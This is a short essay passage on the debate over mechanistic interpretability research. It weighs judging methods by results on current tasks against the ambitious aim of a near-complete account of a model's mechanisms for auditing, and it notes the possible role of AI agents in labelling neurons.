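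Critics of the change also object to judging every method by its results on today's tasks. A method that reads activations is then compared with easier alternatives, such as asking the model, and the methods that perform best may not be those that lead to understanding. They add that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that few people could have predicted their uses. Defenders reply that most progress is incremental and that partial methods can reduce risks substantially even if nobody fully explains a network.

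The best argument for the ambitious programme, I think, concerns what auditors miss.

A tool that finds some problems can't establish that a model has none, but a nearly complete account of the model's mechanisms might. Even that account could leave more than one explanation of the same behaviour, as in the "exclusive or" network, and it would have to cover mechanisms that ordinary text never activates. Producing such an account may become easier now that AI agents can label neurons and group features automatically. We don't yet know whether agents can also combine those labels into an explanation of a long answer.
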